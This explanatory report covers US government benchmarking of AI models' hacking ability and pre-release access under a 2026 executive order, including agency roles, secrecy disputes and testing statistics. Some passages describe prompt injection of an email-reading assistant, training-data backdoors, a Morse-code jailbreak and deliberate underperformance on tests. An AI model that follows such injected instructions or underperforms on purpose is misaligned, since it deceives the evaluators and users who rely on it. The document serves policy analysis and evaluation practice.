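# US government benchmarking and pre-release access to AI models as a way to find cyber vulnerabilities

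## What is being tested, and which agencies do it

Since 2024, US government agencies have tested some AI models before their public release. The companies that build the models take part voluntarily. One purpose is to learn how well a model can attack computer systems, and therefore how much harm it could do if misused. A model that can break into software should also be able to find its vulnerabilities, so another hope is that defenders who get the model first can fix them before attackers have anything comparable.

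President Trump formalised government benchmarking and pre-release access on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order creates a classified benchmark (a standard set of scored tests) for hacking ability. It also creates a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other outside organisations receive it. Whether this leads to anyone finding and fixing a flaw depends on several steps handled by different agencies.

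### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A program that hospitals use for online appointments might give each patient's record a number that appears in the page's web address. If the program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the record belongs to them, anyone with an account can change the number and read someone else's record.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware, cryptography or an AI system that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. Here it is a short script that tries every possible number and saves every file. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maker does not know about it and so has no fix to offer. The patch is a new version of the program that includes the check, and it protects a hospital only after that hospital installs it.

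Most serious vulnerabilities are much harder to see than this one. Many come from how a program handles memory, and an attacker may have to combine several to succeed. Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are different skills, and a person or a model can have one without the other.

### Three meanings of one phrase

People use "AI-enabled cyber vulnerability" and similar phrases for three different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

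A cyber vulnerability can mean an ability that a model gives an attacker. Suppose that someone who cannot program asks a model to get into the hospital's records, and the model writes the script and runs it. The software is no weaker than before, but more people can now exploit its flaws. The benchmark in the executive order concerns this kind of ability. Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news outlet, described the National Security Agency's task as judging whether a given AI could be a dangerously powerful tool for hackers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency, has treated the same danger as a problem of misuse. Its draft guideline on managing misuse risk has one appendix on cyber attacks and another on chemical and biological ones.

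It can also mean an existing flaw in other software that a model can find. Here the model reads the appointment program's code, notices the missing check and reports it. AI had no part in creating the flaw. The order provides for this kind of work through a clearinghouse under the Treasury, which is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches.

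A "cyber vulnerability" can also be a flaw in the AI system itself. Suppose a hospital adds an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can look up records. A stranger sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and sends back a patient's file. This works even if the assistant is bad at hacking. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines security in this sense as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and includes the theft of models and attacks on their training data. Slides from a workshop that NIST (2026) held in January list a good deal of work on the subject, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a series of challenges in detecting "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data.

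The early-access scheme of June 2026 mainly concerns models' hacking ability and, through it, flaws in ordinary software. Other programmes at NIST and the NSA handle most of the work on the security of AI systems themselves. The two subjects overlap somewhat because an attacker who takes control of a poorly protected model gains whatever hacking ability it has. But a secure model may still score high on a hacking benchmark and be very useful to an attacker.

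### From early access to a patch

Put together, the parts of the order imply a sequence like this:

1. A developer with a strong model approaches the government before release and lets government testers use it.
2. The testers run the model through the classified benchmark of cyber ability.
3. The Director of the NSA decides whether the result passes a classified threshold. If it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
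4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model before general release, mainly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. Agencies and partners point the model at the software they depend on. The clearinghouse confirms the flaws that they report, decides which matter most and coordinates the patches.
6. The developer releases the model more widely. By then, if all has gone well, the worst of the flaws that it could find have patches.

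The benchmark comes early in this sequence, and it measures a model's hacking ability rather than finding new flaws in software. Hacking benchmarks usually consist of exercises whose answers the examiners already know. An exercise might use a program with a planted flaw, or an old version of real software whose flaw has long been public, and include a hidden string of text that the model can reach only if its attack succeeds. If a model solves 80 out of 100 exercises, the examiners learn that it has considerable ability, but they learn nothing new about those 80 programs.

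In the hospital's case, a high score would suggest that the model could notice a missing check of that kind, but not that this program lacks one. To find that out, someone has to give the model the program's code or a running copy, let it search, and then confirm what it reports, because models also report flaws that do not exist. This work needs different targets and staff from benchmarking, and often the system owner's permission. The contents of the US benchmark are secret, so it could in principle include current software with undiscovered flaws, but the order describes it only as a way to assess the capabilities of models. Before any search begins, the score helps officials decide which models defenders ought to have first.

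The order only loosely connects the benchmark and early-access window, which are in one section, to the clearinghouse, which is in another. The paragraph on the clearinghouse doesn't require it to scan software with a covered frontier model, and the section on early access doesn't require the government to spend its 30 days looking for flaws in real systems. The closest link is an instruction to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make it easier for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

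The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the review window as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. It concluded that such a process "may increase the potential for earlier detection of vulnerabilities". This cautious wording seems about right as a reading of the text alone, since the order makes discovery possible but someone still has to decide to look for vulnerabilities.

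### Who does what

Companies deal first with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. The centre took a new name in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses that name, says its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its three stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models, including for flaws in the AI systems themselves, such as backdoors.

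NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public account of how CAISI tests models before release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or missing safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. This lets evaluators measure what the model can do without those restrictions. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

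By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total is hard to interpret because it also includes assessments done after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations dealt with hacking. They were not all searches for flaws in real software.

The NSA, the Pentagon's agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking, has the decisive role under the executive order. It develops the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but its director alone determines which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not say whether the NSA's own AI security centre runs the benchmark. When the centre opened, the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* described its purpose as promoting the secure adoption of AI across the national security agencies and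 the defence industry. That work is about protecting AI systems, while the benchmark measures models' ability to attack other people's systems.

The public documents do not make clear how CAISI and the NSA divide the work. CAISI has the agreements with companies and two years of experience testing their models, but the order does not name it and gives NIST as a whole only a consulting role. However, CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, so both agencies could use the same access. The Congressional Research Service listed the proper roles for technical work, such as developing the benchmark, among the points the order leaves unclear.

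The other American bodies are involved mostly after the testing. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies, can issue binding directives to those agencies, and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy, has a consulting role in both the NSA's designations and the clearinghouse.

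Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no role in the order, but much of what outsiders know about tests of this kind comes from it. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, became a partner of the American centre in 2024 and remains one. It publishes many of its results on both released and unreleased models. Less is public about American testing. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, and the new benchmark is classified. Outsiders therefore have to use British results, and the developers' own, in place of much American evidence that only the government can see. Those results show what testing with early access can measure, but not what the NSA's benchmark contains or how well it works.

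### From 2023 to the alarm over Mythos

The two American centres date from the same few months. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023 (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI, and the Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST.

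The institute first gained access to unreleased models through its first agreements, which it reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under the agreements, it would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety. NIST says the two institutes later conducted joint testing.

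President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived with a different emphasis and a new name, CAISI, which dropped the word "safety". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI more security work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a passage from the plan that directs NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks cover AI failures. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the plan, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

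In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm because it could find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and Executive Order 14409 followed within two months. Government testers had been examining hacking as one of several dangers, but under the order it is the only one that determines whether a model is "covered".

### The new names of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" to the maximum extent the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026), which draws on internal documents and recordings of meetings, reports that the order is reshaping communications and digital systems at NASA and has raised concerns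 among employees. The new term can also cause confusion, because it now means AI in the titles of federal agencies, while researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

Both testing bodies have changed their names to include "Super Intelligence". NIST confirms that CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA now calls its unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI still lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, under the name CAISI. The agreements and tests from 2025 and most of 2026 also use the older name.

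## The rules for early access

A developer can give the US government an unreleased model in two ways. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, as five companies have done since 2024, or it can use the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of danger and do not lead to a formal decision about a model. Under the order, hacking ability alone is supposed to determine whether a model counts as covered. The order is public, but the White House has not published the framework that puts it into practice.

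### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test models before release, often with reduced safeguards, and assess them again afterward.

The second look is useful because the released version has its safeguards back on. Testers who already know what the unrestricted model can do can better judge whether those safeguards work.

NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026 lists several purposes for the agreements, including sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. It does not list searching other companies' software for flaws. It also mentions no threshold, no time limit on access, and no group of organisations that should receive the model next. It does not require developers to act if their model does alarmingly well at hacking.

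NIST also described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The White House was working on its own scheme at the time. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said CAISI had to take the announcement down shortly after posting it. The order issued four weeks later gave CAISI no role.

### Section 3 of the executive order

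The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the benchmark and design the framework.

Paragraph (a) requires the three agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Maintaining it presumably means adding harder exercises as models improve. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its own model scored.

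The paragraph then gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. The drafting leaves some doubt about who decides whether a particular model passes the threshold, because the only determination mentioned up to that point is where to set it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes the sentence to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, which is the natural way to make the scheme work.

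Paragraph (b) lists what the framework must allow developers to do:

- They can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- They can work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

These are all voluntary, and 30 days is a maximum, so a company can offer a week of access, or none, without violating the order.

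The 30 days of access apply to covered models, but the government can hardly know that a model is covered until it has tested it. The order does not specify whether testers get some access before the 30 days begin or the benchmark uses up part of that time.

Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and anyone who stole a copy that lacked safeguards would gain the hacking ability that worries the government. Limits on use matter because the NSA, as an intelligence agency, might want a strong hacking model for its own operations. The order lists these subjects but sets no terms for them, and under a general clause, no one has a legal right to enforce the order against the United States. A developer that wants protection it can rely on in court needs a separate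 contract or nondisclosure agreement.

The order sets no eligibility criteria for trusted partners, no limit on their number and no minimum period of early access. The law firm Fenwick warned clients in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the undefined criteria could have competitive consequences. A bank that gets a powerful model early can use it to find flaws in its systems, but it may also gain a commercial advantage over a bank that has to wait.

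Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one, and the government keeps any powers it has under other laws. The wording alone does not determine whether companies feel free to refuse early access in practice.

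### When the 30 days end

The order's early-access window runs up to the date on which a developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Release to the public comes later, and the order sets no date for it. Fenwick read this correctly, but many accounts misdescribe the window. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* described it as access 30 days before a model's public release, and Axios described it similarly.

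Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March. The government could have it from 30 January. The order permits the developer to let the banks and power companies work with the model for six weeks before releasing it to the public in mid-April, about ten weeks after the government got it. It also permits the developer to give them only two days and release the model to the public on 3 March.

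If trusted partners get only a short period of access, most of the benefit of early access for finding vulnerabilities could be lost, even if the government has had its full 30 days. Trusted partners run the systems that need protecting and can install a patch as soon as they have one. Government testers may spend much of their time measuring the model.

The wording is also unclear about allies. In May, a technology industry source asked whether giving a model to the US government would prevent a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew yet whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios'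 questions. If UK AISI had to wait until the US access window closed, it would have less time to test new models, and the public would probably learn less about them before release.

### From 90 days to 30

President Trump had planned to sign a version of the order with a much longer window on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked draft in full. Its section 3 is almost word for word what he signed twelve days later, except that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days. As in the final version, that window ended when the model was released to other trusted partners. The draft also described the framework as voluntary and contained the same bar on licensing.

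Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. WIRED reported that AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. According to Gizmodo, which drew partly on Politico's reporting, Sacks also told Trump that the companies were already cooperating with the government and that a federal review could slow them down, and he raised fears that a voluntary scheme would one day become compulsory.

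Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited Sacks with securing the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models. The framework in the leaked draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models, so only the window visibly changed. Sacks may have helped to keep the other two terms, since the same source said some people were pushing for a mandatory scheme.

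PixelMind's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window* reports that some in the industry wanted only 14 days. It is a brief second-hand summary of an Axios report, so this figure is less certain than the other two. The final window is a third of what the White House first proposed and, if the 14-day figure is right, about twice what those companies asked for.

### The framework of August 2026

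The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials met with companies the next day to go through it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Reports differ on how much those companies had seen beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be true if the companies had read a draft but not the final version. They could not take the final version home, and the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so they have had to work largely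 from memory.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who described the document to reporters. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. According to its sources, a covered frontier model under the framework is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, while anyone can download an open model's weights and run it.

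The same sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This seems inconsistent with the order, which provides for a measured threshold of hacking ability. Companies may use the framework's loose description only to judge when to approach the government, which then uses the classified benchmark to decide whether the model is covered. But if officials treat the loose description as the definition, they have much more discretion than the order suggests.

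The exclusion of open models is a bigger departure from the order, which makes no such exception. An open model that passed the NSA's threshold would be at least as useful to attackers as a closed one with the same score, because people can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. Early access would be especially valuable for such a model, but the framework apparently does not provide for it. CAISI can still assess open models, including foreign ones, but an assessment after release gives defenders no head start.

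Under other reported provisions, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log access in detail. These measures would carry out the order's requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the NSA in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to provide models as close as possible to public release. This helps testing, since results from an early version may not apply to the finished one. But a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to release it quickly, and may be reluctant to delay for several weeks to give trusted partners early access.

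The White House had still not released the document by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At about the same time, Axios' sources said that important points remained unsettled even for participants, including how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. They also said the final text had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release.

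### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's argument that the executive branch was now choosing, without any legal authority, which companies could release their products and which customers could have them.

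The order disclaims any power of preclearance, so the first half of that claim goes beyond it. The second half is closer to the text, because the order gives the government a role in selecting trusted partners.

The lawsuit has revealed very little of the framework's substance. In September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the office had redacted nearly everything of interest. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of document. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found.

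The details of the refusal come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a little-known news site about the letter and the accompanying index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal itself. The index lists three kinds of record:

| Record | Length | Date | Grounds for withholding it |
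|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged deliberations |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Privileged deliberations |
| Correspondence telling AI companies which trusted partners could have access | 46 pages in 28 records | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, commercial confidentiality |

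The list includes correspondence about access to "a covered model", so the government appears to have treated at least one model as covered by 17 September. It had also begun to clear partners by 25 June, more than a month before it finished the framework. The office said it withheld the names because they derive from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed their own customers and the government approved them.

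The government now relies on the national security exemption, which covers classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios pointed out at the time. When Axios asked about publication, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or only parts of it may qualify for the exemption, but they claim in the letter that they could not separate out any releasable passage. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

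### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If its exercises became public, the solutions would probably end up in models' training data, and a model could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. A developer that knew the exercises could also train its model to fail them, to avoid the delay and scrutiny that coverage under the rules may bring.

Publication might also help attackers. Detailed scores would show them which model is best at which kind of attack. If the benchmark includes undiscovered flaws in current software, publishing the exercises would reveal those flaws to attackers. A columnist in Semafor's *View* added that the review gives the government a head start in understanding offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, and that it would want to keep what it learns private anyway.

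These arguments are all about exercises and results, and are much weaker when applied to a seven-page document about procedure. An examination board can publish its rules and syllabus while keeping the questions secret. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that some details could help someone carry out an AI-powered attack, but argues there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

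Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question, because developers could then aim to score just below it. The agencies could keep that number secret and still publish who may apply for review, who carries it out, what protections a model receives and how the government chooses partners. They could also withhold any security details that would help a thief.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. If the framework excludes open models and less advanced ones, many of these companies have no immediate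 obligations. But a small developer with a strong closed model in development has to guess whether the government will want to see it, while its larger competitors have at least read the rules once.

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists raises a different objection, which publication alone would not resolve. The Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In a paper for the federation, Liu argues that this leaves no qualified outside party to catch mistakes.

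The government could underrate a dangerous model if the exercises miss a kind of attack at which it excels, or if the testers use it badly. The model would then be left uncovered, trusted partners might never get it early, and outsiders would see neither the score nor the reason for it. The director must consult other officials, and several offices reportedly take part in the review, but the officials who comment on a result may not have repeated the test.

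Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term sponsoring agreements. Several already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that the order puts in charge, and have the secure facilities and technical staff needed for assessments. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

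This proposal has the advantage of not requiring the government to reveal anything to the public. Scientists with security clearances could examine the exercises, rerun some tests and tell the NSA where it had gone wrong. The order already allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers, so it may not need amending.

However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. They would be well suited to finding technical errors, but less able to resist pressure from senior officials who favour or dislike a particular company. Liu also acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and resources. Because the window is 30 days at most, the centres would probably do better to check the benchmark in advance and review a sample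 of decisions afterwards than to examine every model before its release.

Under a separate White House accord, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will choose and pay its own auditors, and the announced terms give them no role in checking the NSA's benchmark.

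Liu's second, simpler proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The government could keep the names of the chosen organisations confidential. If the government now draws partners mainly from developers' customer lists, it may never consider a regional power company or rural hospital that has no contract with an AI developer. Published criteria would at least let such organisations find out whether they qualify and ask for access.

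## What a pre-release test can and cannot prove

The Director of the NSA has to decide from test results whether a model's hacking ability passes the threshold, and a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a test system, and the testers have checked that the attack was genuine, they know it can do this under the test conditions. If it fails, they know only that it did not get in with the instructions, tools and computing budget they gave it, and someone else might succeed with the same model a week later.

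*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's evaluation of its own model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because other people may have better tools, more computing power or a better sense of the model's strengths. The same reasoning applies to the NSA. It can have firm grounds for calling a model covered, but a finding that a model falls below the threshold is always provisional. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

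A model that fails a test may really lack the ability being tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists.

### Thirty failures and five hundred attempts

Suppose testers give a model the same exercise 30 times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, that chance is about 0.1%, so the testers can safely rule out a success rate that high. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, it is about 21%, so 30 failures would not be unusual.

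Statisticians often set the upper limit on a success rate at the value that would give the observed result only a 5% chance of occurring. If p is the true success rate per attempt, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 9.5%. After 30 straight failures, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 9.5%, but they can't say it is zero. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures.

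A model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts can still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Yet the same model would have about a 74% chance of failing all 30 of the testers' runs.

Repeating an attempt is also cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking exercises that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large budgets. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and its average cost was about $10 a run. At that price, 500 attempts cost about $5,000, and an attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time would spend about $1,000 per success.

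In practice, attempts are rarely fully independent. A model that lacks knowledge it needs will fail the five-hundredth attempt for the same reason it failed the first. Repeated attacks on a bank's live network would also probably alert its defenders long before the five-hundredth. The calculation applies best when attackers can work undetected, for example by searching a copy of a program's code or developing an exploit on their own machines.

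An average score can hide whether repeated attempts would help an attacker. A model that scores 1% on a benchmark might reliably solve one exercise in a hundred and never solve the rest, so repetition wouldn't help. Or it might have a 1% chance of solving each exercise, so 500 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Testers need the results for each exercise to tell which is true.

The choice of exercises adds another uncertainty, because even a precise score on 100 exercises reflects only a sample of possible attacks. NIST has published a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy on the wider class of problems that a benchmark represents, and has tried it on 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

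### Getting the best out of a model

Testers can make a model's failure more informative mainly through better elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. They rewrite unclear instructions, provide better tools, let the model reason for longer and help it keep track of a long attack. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, in which elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than the choice of model version did. A poor set-up could therefore make a new model look no better than an old one.

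Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. If testers keep adjusting their instructions until a model does well on certain exercises, the score may reflect how well the instructions fit those exercises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators whose ten members include the US and Britain, gives guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using a handful of exercises for first experiments and about 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. The document mainly concerns simpler automated tests, but many of its practices also apply to agents that carry out attacks.

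Success rates in hacking tests depend heavily on the computing budget. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's exercises only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. UK AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold.

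In later work, *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI concluded that testers should report a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score understates what the model could do with more computing. If it has flattened, further failures are better evidence of a real limit, at least with those tools. Reporting the curve is probably the best reply to the objection that a failed test proves nothing.

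A small token budget lowers a model's results most on long exercises. UK AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Results also depend on how testers divide the tokens between runs. Many short runs raise the chance that at least one will succeed, but one long run gives the model time to explore and fix its mistakes, so it could solve an exercise that it would fail in 500 short runs.

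Testers also need to know why a model failed. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range (a simulated network) that UK AISI built to test attacks on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck in the range's office IT, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which reviewed 6,390 transcripts from tests of OpenAI's o1, reports refusals and faults in tool use. Either can lower a score for reasons other than a lack of ability.

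A test can also be too easy to show how strong a model is. The longest tasks in UK AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours, and the newest models solved them almost every time. UK AISI therefore could not tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. Such a test can still show whether a model passes a threshold well within the test's range, but officials who want to know how far past the threshold the model is need longer and harder exercises.

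### Safeguards off and on

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with reduced or no safeguards, which developers often give CAISI. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability, even though the model would not refuse an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen it.

Testing with safeguards on measures how much help an attacker can get from the product as released. The result is only a lower bound, so the developer can't use it to prove that the safeguards hold. If the testers get past the safeguards, they have proved a weakness, but if they don't, a more inventive user still might. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a model that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release.

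A report of a score therefore needs to state which version the testers used.

### Three kinds of access

What a tester can find also depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time for testing.

With "black-box" access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also shows them some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). With "white-box" access, they can examine and change all of the model's internal calculations.

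A model may have learned something that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. The model's output probabilities help testers estimate success rates from fewer samples. This is probably more useful for short answers than for attacks with thousands of steps, which testers still have to run.

Testers benefit from knowing about the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. For example, testers who know that the developer scored much higher than they did can look for a fault in their own set-up.

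Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers are likely to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
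| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model chooses words, and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and more specific weaknesses in safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations and filters, and more flexible fine-tuning | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Suppressed abilities, deliberate underperformance and some hidden backdoors |

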